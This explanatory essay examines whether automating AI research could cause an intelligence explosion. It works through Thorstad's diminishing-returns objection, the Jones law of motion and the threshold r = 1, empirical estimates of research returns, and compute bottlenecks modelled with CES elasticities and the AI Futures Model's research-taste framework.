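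Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He pointed out that self-improvement is only one route to fast gains. Go-playing programs had just improved very quickly without doing anything he would call redesigning themselves. That shows AI can advance quickly in one domain, but it leaves open what happens when AI does the research. Yudkowsky's earlier paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had raised that question and identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much a mind gains when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again.

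### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives the fullest philosophical statement of the sceptical case. Thorstad accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis requires that growth to stay exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders need extraordinary evidence for it.

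He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish live in shallow water and bite easily, while the remaining ones are deeper and warier. His examples come from several industries:

- American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one per billion in the 2000s, after inflation.
- Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
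- Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing the labour and capital they put into it, because research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would also face diminishing returns. They might handle a huge stock of knowledge better than people do, but fishing-out, where the easier ideas are found first and the harder ones remain, would happen whoever did the research. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large if it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

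Thorstad then examines replies from defenders of the singularity. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (quality-weighted design effort) divided by recalcitrance (how much of that effort each further gain takes). Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible for early gains, but thinks they do not show that the gains would continue.

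Thorstad also makes a weaker argument, based on a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computation produced at best linear gains in performance. But this result depends on how performance is measured, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad reasonably replies that anyone who prefers another measure should supply one. Takeoff models do, because they measure improvements in AI by how much research it can do.

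Thorstad also concedes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, including an earlier one by Davidson. He therefore disagrees with the modellers about the size of the effect and whether anyone has good evidence for it.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied directly in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. For the strong version, they offer data on machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

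### Putting the objection into an equation

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) begins with a toy example in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Now suppose that each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half, and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. In the toy model, efficiency reaches infinity after eight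 months. As in Solomonoff's series, the dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

Economists have a general version of this. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of A, which here stands for the efficiency of AI software. I is the research input and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The other two symbols carry Chollet's two complaints:

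- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling A halves the growth that a given amount of research produces.
- λ is the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Davidson's guess of 1.6 times as much corresponds to a λ of about 0.7.

Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous. Research drives progress, but steady progress needs ever more research.

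AI research also takes computation for experiments. Suppose that labour L and experimental computation K combine as

I = L^α × K^(1−α)

where α is the weight of labour. If α is 0.5, doubling labour alone raises the research input by 41%. (This formula assumes that labour and computation can partly replace each other, which is a disputed point of its own.)

Then let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A while K stays where it is. The research input is then proportional to A^α. Substituting that into the law of motion gives

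growth rate of A = constant × A^(λα − β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β). Doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last.

If β is larger than λα, ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds useful research, and doublings take longer and longer. If λα is larger, they take less and less time. The two are equal when

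r = λα/β = 1

This r is the returns to software research. It combines Good's argument, which is about λα, with the critics' argument, which is about β. The earlier growth equation, dA/dt = kA^p, is the same model with p = 1 + λα − β.

### Two worked cases

Small differences between β and λα add up. In the table, the first doubling takes one month in every case. The middle column has β equal to λα, and in the columns on either side the two differ by 0.1.

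| Doublings completed | Increase in A | Time taken, β − λα = −0.1 | Time taken, β = λα | Time taken, β − λα = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.4 months | 5 months | 5.8 months |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 7.5 months | 10 months | 13.9 months |
| 20 | million-fold | 11.2 months | 20 months | 3.5 years |
| 40 | trillion-fold | 14.0 months | 3.3 years | 17 years |

When β − λα is −0.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. After ten doublings, the doubling time has fallen from one month to about two weeks, and A would reach infinity just before the end of the fifteenth month. When β − λα is +0.1, each doubling takes 107% as long as the last, and after ten the doubling time has risen to two months. Thorstad is right that a small drag compounds, since after forty doublings the doubling time is 16 months.

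But the slowing case is still very fast at first, completing ten and a half doublings by the time the explosive case reaches infinity. Eth and Davidson give an example with a sharper slowdown, where r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They guess that this is similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI from software and hardware combined. This gives the weak version of the hypothesis some support, though it depends on the first doubling taking only a month.

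The difference β − λα also equals λα × (1/r − 1), so r determines whether progress speeds up, but how strongly it does so also depends on λα. If λ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, then λα is 0.35, and the two cases in the table have an r of about 1.4 and 0.8. Even with an r of 3, each doubling would take about 85% as long as the last. Eth and Davidson get 63% from the same r because their example ignores the loss from parallel work. An estimate of r alone can therefore make an explosion look much faster than it does in the full equation.

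### Slower growth without a plateau

People often run together two ways for AI progress to disappoint: it can get slower or it can stop. With r below 1, the law of motion only makes it slower. In the +0.1 case the solution is

A = (1 + 0.072t)^10

where t is the number of months. It is a power of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential but has no upper limit. After 17 years A has grown a trillionfold, and it grows by more each month than it did the month before.

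World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same distinction. If each increment of capability is harder to achieve than the last, growth decays towards zero, and if returns increase, capability diverges to infinity in finite time. In the first case, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero while the level keeps rising, instead of levelling off as in an S-curve. For example, if someone adds a dollar to their savings every year, the total keeps growing but its percentage growth rate decays towards zero.

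A keeps growing without a ceiling even if ideas become much harder to find. When β − λα is 1, A grows linearly. When it is 2, A grows with the square root of time, so multiplying A by 100 requires about 10,000 times as much elapsed time. Over a few years, this growth might look flat on a chart. A has a ceiling only if something else changes, such as β growing without limit as software approaches the best that is possible.

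Chollet has since made a claim of that second kind. In a series of posts in March 2026, quoted by Asia Times, he described intelligence as a conversion ratio with a bound. He compared improving it to "making the ball rounder", where any further gain is marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. If he is right, growth levels off whatever the value of r. His 2017 argument about the effort that science takes does not imply such a bound.

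### Other quantities called r

Papers use r for different quantities. Erdil and colleagues define it as λ/β, leaving out the weight of labour, α. Their definition describes human researchers whose supply of computation grows along with them, and it gives too high a figure for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Ord uses r for the exponent p. Like the returns λα/β, p has its threshold at 1, so the two are easy to confuse, but their values generally differ away from the threshold. With λα at 0.35, for example, returns of 2 correspond to an exponent of only 1.175.

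Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses r for something unrelated, the fraction of available hypotheses that would prove productive if tested. When r is 1, every hypothesis is productive, so a more intelligent researcher has no advantage in choosing among them. Luuk also uses β for the researcher's intelligence.

### Estimating r

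The simplest way to estimate λ/β is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research input. When research input grows at a steady percentage rate for long enough, the law of motion implies that A grows at λ/β times that rate.

Moore's law has an unusually long data record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings, so λ/β is about 5. Thorstad uses the same history as evidence against explosive growth. Ideas in chipmaking did get harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of density. The effort was hard to sustain because people had to be trained and paid.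 If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, there would have been 32 times as many after five doublings, more than the 18-fold increase required.

Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms' patents per unit of research input are increasing, while firms' growth has declined after controlling for patents. But patents are an awkward measure of research output. Erdil and colleagues note that changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file even if their research stays the same.

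Erdil and colleagues compare four methods of estimating the returns to research. The growth-rate ratio, which they call naive, gives rough answers. Linear regression on a simplified version of the law does better when there is enough data. The other two methods are their own, and both treat progress as a random process with an upward trend. Maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable, while a Bayesian version starts from prior beliefs and suits short data series. They tried these on American productivity, computer chess and other kinds of software. Allowing for randomness matters because software does not improve smoothly. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, made many small gains between 2013 and 2024 and one large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks.

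Eth and Davidson collected the results of this work and added a rough calculation of their own:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, computation needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem | 3.5 |
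| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022, for comparison | about 5 |

The researchers give the most weight to their estimate for image recognition, which has a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their crudest estimate, for algorithms in general, is 4. It divides the median efficiency gain across many classes of algorithm, 28% a year on large problems, by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014.

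Eth and Davidson then adjusted the image-recognition figure by judgement. Software also improves through fine-tuning, better tools around the model and faster running. These gains multiply with those from training algorithms, which might raise r by a factor of up to two. Counting new capabilities, and not only doing the same thing with less computation, might raise it by another factor of up to two. Their best guess for r was therefore 1 to 4.

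However, all the data come from a period when researchers had more computation every year. The extra computation let them run more and larger experiments, and each new scale may have made new easy discoveries possible. Both sources of progress would run out if the stock of chips were fixed. Eth and Davidson lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which is roughly equivalent to setting α to a half. They think that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, and that nobody can be confident either way.

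The value 1 falls well inside the lowered range. Adjustments based on judgement are also larger than the statistical uncertainty in r. The measured range for image recognition spans a factor of three, while the two upward adjustments together could multiply r by four and the downward one halves it.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement over r comes from its denominator, the growth rate of research input, because nobody knows which people to count as working on a given problem. Erdil and colleagues give the example of a chess engine, for which a researcher could count the handful of people on the leading projects or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. Narrow groups usually start small and grow quickly, so they give a lower r than broad ones. For image recognition, Davidson's 2023 calculation used a 16-month doubling time for efficiency and got 2.5,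 before halving it. A later analysis by Epoch AI used a doubling time of about nine months, which alone should give a higher r, but got 1.4. Its measure of research input must have grown much faster than the 20% a year that Davidson assumed.

Measuring research input by spending has the opposite effect and makes r look lower than it is. If a company doubles its research budget, part of the money goes into higher salaries and part into hiring people who are less capable than those it already has, so its true research input less than doubles.

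The estimate of r also depends on the method used to calculate it. Kirk-Giannini's draft reply to Thorstad, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave r for linear programming as 1.51. A commenter checked the source and found 1.08. Kirk-Giannini explained that he had deliberately used the naive estimate, because he trusted the simple ratio more than a complicated model whose form might introduce errors. Both figures come from the same data in the same paper, and both are above the threshold, but 1.08 is only just above it.

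Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of research input measures returns accurately only if both rates have been steady for a long time. If the *growth rate* of research input suddenly rises, progress lags behind and the ratio comes out too low. If the *level* of input jumps and then goes back to growing as before, progress speeds up at once and the ratio comes out too high. AI research has had many changes of both kinds in recent years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cheryl Wu and co-authors, 2026) lists how to measure returns when growth isn't steady as an open problem.

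It is also unclear what A should measure. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would, but they have no data for converting one into the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats them separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output it gets from each unit of computation on those tasks. Increasing efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while increasing capability lets them do new kinds of work. Each has its own ratio of an observable growth rate to the growth of research inputs. Separating them is probably better, since AI becoming more efficient at half of research tasks is very different from AI learning to do the other half.

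The derivation also assumes that twice the efficiency means twice the research labour, which the commenters doubted too. One pointed out that a model with twice as long to think doesn't give answers that are twice as good, and that AI copies are identical, whereas each human hire brings different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered by imagining an outstanding researcher called Ava. If a laboratory could duplicate her, each copy could retrain and work on a different problem, while a laboratory that hired normally would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots.

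Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and the equation has room for them.

If doubling efficiency multiplies useful research labour by only 2^γ, the threshold becomes λαγ/β = 1. With γ at 0.8, an r of 1.2 gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, just below the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues have a more basic worry. Any serious measure of research input should at least predict progress better than the assumption that input makes no difference (λ = 0), but they report that often no measure does. In those cases, the data are too noisy to show that research effort matters, let alone how much.

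### Linked feedback loops

The models discussed so far treat software as improving on its own. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model networks of fields in which progress in one speeds up research in others.

Suppose that AI does all the research in both software and hardware, and that nothing else is scarce. Better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, so progress in each field speeds up research in the other. Under the law of motion, growth then accelerates if r(software) + r(hardware) is greater than 1. If each field had returns of 0.6, growth would slow down in either one alone, but their combined returns of 1.2 would make it accelerate. Estimates for hardware are around 5, so the sum is well above 1 in this model even if software returns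 are at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. The weak point is the assumption that nothing else is scarce, since hardware progress also depends on equipment and factories.

### Are ideas in AI research getting harder to find?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) studied AI research directly. According to the economist Noah Smith, who summarised their work on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026, they found that AI progress was getting faster but that each unit of progress took more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

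This is evidence that β is above zero. Every estimate of r in the table above also implies a positive β, including the 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, because r is finite only if β is above zero. An explosion becomes less likely as β rises, but it is ruled out only once β exceeds λα. At any value of r, the equation also predicts that human researchers will need increasing effort for each unit of progress.

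El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws a stronger conclusion from weaker data. He compares annual AI research spending, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, however productive research was.

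*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of the parameters and concludes that the feedback loops are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that they are too weak by a factor of roughly five to ten.

A shortfall today is compatible with an r above 1, because people still do much of the research. In Davidson's simplified formula, AI that has automated a share f of research tasks contributes only that share of the growth in research labour, so progress accelerates only if f × r > 1. With an r of 1.4, AI would have to automate about 71% of the tasks before progress accelerated, and with an r of 2, half of them. With an r below 1, even full automation would not make progress accelerate.

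## Can AI labour make up for scarce computing power?

The threshold of r = 1 depends on a formula in which researchers and computation can partly replace each other. Many sceptics reject that formula because researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work without training a model with it. These experiments need chips, and copying an AI researcher does not produce more chips. A million AI researchers sharing one company's computers might soon have more ideas than they could test.

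In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson calls scarce computing power one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone. AI researchers might reach a very fast pace by making the best possible use of every experiment, but they could not hold it with a fixed number of chips. Progress would slow down again because ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

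### Nine hundred times the labour

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1 the inputs are complements, like lorries and drivers: a haulage firm with ten lorries gains little from its hundredth driver. Above 1 they are substitutes. Economists usually write this as a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

I = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

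As before, I is the research input, L is labour, K is the computation available for experiments and α is the weight of labour. The exponent ρ is 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes L^α × K^(1−α), the version that gives the threshold r = 1.

For a worked example, take a scenario from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour. Let L and K both start at 1, give them equal weight, and keep K fixed. With ρ = −0.4, which means σ is about 0.71, 900^ρ is 0.066 and

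I = (0.5 × 0.066 + 0.5)^(−2.5) ≈ 4.8

So 900 times the labour gives less than five times the research input. The labour term inside the brackets is already close to zero, and adding more labour shrinks it further. With unlimited labour the term disappears, which leaves 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times the original research input.

If σ is 1, the research input rises by the square root of 900, which is 30. If σ is 2, it rises 240-fold.

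| Elasticity σ | ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 240 | 250,000 | no limit |

Every elasticity below 1 implies a hard limit, but the limit is very sensitive to ρ and would be about 1,000 with ρ = −0.1. σ is hard to measure because the five rows are fairly close together at ten times the labour, and nobody has yet observed a laboratory with 900 times its usual staff.

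The value of 0.71 comes from an argument by researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. They said that this would be enough to make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson was not sure where the tenfold figure came from, but the law of motion gives something like it. When labour grows and computation does not, the effective weight of labour falls, and r falls with it. If r starts at 1.5 with a weight of one half, it reaches 1 when the weight has dropped to a third. That happens once labour has grown 5.7-fold if σ is 0.71, or 32-fold if σ is 0.83. If r starts at 4 with the same weight, labour must grow about 130-fold or 17,000-fold before r reaches 1. The same bottleneck could therefore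 stop one explosion early and let another continue much longer, depending on where r starts.

Scarce computing power limits research input, and so the speed of progress. Once extra AI researchers stop helping, software keeps improving, but progress slows as it would in a laboratory with a constant number of human researchers.

### Evidence from four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one for AI research. They first worked out what an explosion requires with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, computation stops mattering in the long run and the condition is λ/β > 1, which is easier to meet than the usual λα/β > 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers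 could then set off an explosion.

Their condition is met only if growth accelerates for ever. A run in which software improves 17,000-fold and then stalls does not meet it, though few people living through that run would consider the gains small.

To estimate σ, they looked at how labs responded to prices. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more computation per employee when computation gets cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price halves, the lab doubles its computation per employee when σ is 1 and quadruples it when σ is 2.

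The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gives 27 observations, each of one lab in one year. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook. Wages come from company accounts where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computation is the rental price of the graphics chips each lab was probably using. Nobody outside the labs knows how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

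The paper then estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, in two ways. The first treats labour and raw computation as the inputs to research and gives σ = 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second replaces raw computation with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, those on the scale of the lab's largest models, which take more computation as the models grow. It gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

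The same facts support opposite answers. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If the input is measured in experiments, labs were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they cannot easily replace it.

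Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data. But if raw computation were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the first regression should not have changed its result. It changed the result completely, which favours the second version. In an earlier draft posted for comment, they said they would pick the second if they had to, but noted that an extra variable can make a bad model worse.

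The second estimate has a deeper problem. If research computation is always a third of training computation, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes, so the regression is being used to estimate how labour trades off against an input that doesn't vary in the data. The training figure also appears on both sides of the equation, as a control and, divided by three, in the quantity to be explained, so part of the very close fit (98% of the variation) is automatic.

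Both estimates assume that labs buy researchers and chips at market prices and in the cheapest combination. Commenters doubted this because some computation came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, employees take much of their pay in shares that have risen sharply in value, and a fast-growing lab may be limited by how many people it can train and manage. The study is the best direct evidence on σ in AI research, but its results are compatible with almost any view of how well labour can replace computing power.

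### Getting more out of each experiment

Davidson reports economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed of software progress at somewhere between about 2 and 100 times today's. He objects that people are applying these estimates far outside the range of the data behind them. Labour per unit of capital typically varies by a factor of two in the data, but would vary by many orders of magnitude in an explosion. The estimates also tend to rise when economists look at longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks.

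He also argues that chips are only a means of running experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware, so the number of experiments also grows during a software explosion. The sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Better software reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the frontier models by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

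The two estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour, differ in whether they count raw computation or near-frontier experiments, and the history of the field bears on each differently. Computation for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If raw computation and labour were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and extra chips should now be nearly worthless, yet labs keep buying them. Davidson found this objection persuasive when a commenter raised it. It has less force when applied to near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown. Davidson argues that their number has fallen, since training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against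 an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers rose a great deal over the same years and could have made up the difference.

Whether small experiments can replace large ones is partly an empirical question. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on small models could have dropped it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly finds that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of computation to develop and validate. Three advances that did not depend on scale, including a faster way of computing the attention step in a transformer, together cut the computation a small model needed by a factor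 of about 3.5, and a software explosion would need many such savings.

Other savings don't depend on scale. The interviewees thought that AI researchers could remove subtle bugs, stop failing experiments early, and avoid experiments that answer the wrong question. They could also shift towards work that uses little computation, such as fine-tuning, improving prompts, building tools around the model, or writing high-quality training data. Davidson argues more generally that a lab may have several independent routes to better AI and needs only one that isn't held back by a shortage of chips, whereas the CES formula treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input.

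It is unclear how large the gains would be. The five researchers, interviewed in March 2024, mostly named computation as the main constraint and guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times faster. The most pessimistic researcher thought 30 years of progress would take 10 years, while the most optimistic thought 60 years of progress would take three. One expected the speed-up to fade, with three years of progress taking under four months but ten years of progress taking three or four years.

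In the CES formula with equal weights, a speed-up of 2 to 20 implies an elasticity below 1, between about 0.5 and 0.93. But the formula leaves out duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, a research input 30 times as large speeds up progress only about elevenfold, which is within the guessed range, so an elasticity of 1 fits the guesses as well. The scenario also had the supply of chips growing at its recent rate. The sample was small, with five people found through the interviewers' professional networks.

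The AI Futures Model uses an estimate, based on surveys and interviews, that ten times as much experiment computation makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Cutting computation to a tenth would then slow software progress to about 40% of its previous pace. The model's developers also estimate that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles research output. These figures describe small changes from the present mix of people and chips. They show that computation is already the scarcer input at the margin, but not where the limit lies.

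The weight given to computation matters even if σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses figures for AI labs in which research computation grows at about 130% a year, labour at 85% and software efficiency at 110%. If computation has a weight of two-thirds, total research input grows at about 115%, so λ/β is just under 1. Multiplying by labour's weight of one-third then gives an r of roughly 0.3, far below the threshold. Eth and Davidson gave labour a weight of a half and started from higher returns. The first paper proposes to settle such questions by experiment, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

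Davidson concluded that ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. He thinks that a ρ of −0.2 would make little difference until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. In the table above, however, a ρ of −0.2 already gives only a third of the research input that a ρ of 0 gives at 900 times the labour, and by then the acceleration has ended unless returns started out high.

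Chips may not be the only limit on a large population of AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that only a finite number of researchers can do useful work at once. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and people or AIs have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine the results. Growth models usually assume that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell adds a ceiling that rises only as the tools for coordinating research improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research input, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make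 progress faster without making it keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which case applies. AIs that start with identical knowledge and share every log file should be easier to coordinate than people, which might cause a large one-off jump in the ceiling.

Trammell's argument concerns the number of researchers and doesn't address how good each one is. The AI Futures Project built its model around researcher quality.

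### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the model extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and adjusts for growth in computation and for AI's own contribution to research. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, human researchers are then obsolete, and the third stage covers how fast the AI improves itself.

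Coding and taste enter the model in different places. Coding labour and experiment computation combine in a CES formula, with an elasticity of about 0.87, to give experiment throughput, or how much experimental work the company gets done. Since that elasticity is below 1, throughput has a ceiling. In a typical setting, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, though the developers' 90% range for the limit runs from 2 to about 200. Taste then multiplies the result:

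research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software = research effort / S^β

Here S is software efficiency and β, as before, is how fast ideas get harder to find. Doubling taste doubles the value of every experiment and requires no extra chips. Research effort can therefore keep growing even after throughput reaches its ceiling.

The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. Each further step of that size, measured in standard deviations, multiplies taste by 3.7 again, so an AI three steps above the median would choose experiments worth about 50 times as much as the median researcher's. An AI's position on this scale rises steadily with each doubling of effective compute. As AI overtakes the company's weaker researchers it replaces them, so average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly.

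Now hold computation fixed and ignore any further help from coding. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of software efficiency. Research effort then grows in proportion to S^m, and

growth rate of software = constant × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, each doubling comes faster than the last, which the project calls a taste-only singularity. As in the law of motion, better researchers speed up progress while harder ideas slow it down, with m in place of λα.

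In the model's median case, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so there is no such singularity. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer, because taste doubles only once for every four of these doublings.

The developers were very unsure of these values, and in 38% of their simulations the doublings got faster. In 17% they sped up at least as much as in the project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also lets the company's supply of chips grow. With the settings of developer Eli Lifland, the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. He raised these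 to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, partly because companies with abundant labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. These figures date from December 2025, and the project has since revised its forecasts.

In this model, taste reduces the dependence on chips but does not remove it. In a modified version, an AI company with a tenth of the computation for experiments, AI researchers and training took about six times as long to get through takeoff in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The figure would be 1 if chips made no difference and 10 if progress were strictly proportional to computation. The six-fold slowdown is much larger than the 2.5-fold one implied by the surveys, because the company has less computation for training and AI researchers as well as for experiments.

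The result depends on multiplying taste by throughput, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between choosing experiments well and running them. The model therefore still assumes a value for the disputed number, but in a different place.

One of Forethought's interviewees had the gut reaction that near-optimal experiment design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Forethought also reports the view that noise in experimental data limits how well anyone can choose experiments. If either is right, m would soon fall towards zero. Another interviewee guessed that a few experiments are far more valuable than all the rest, in which case choosing better would help a lot.

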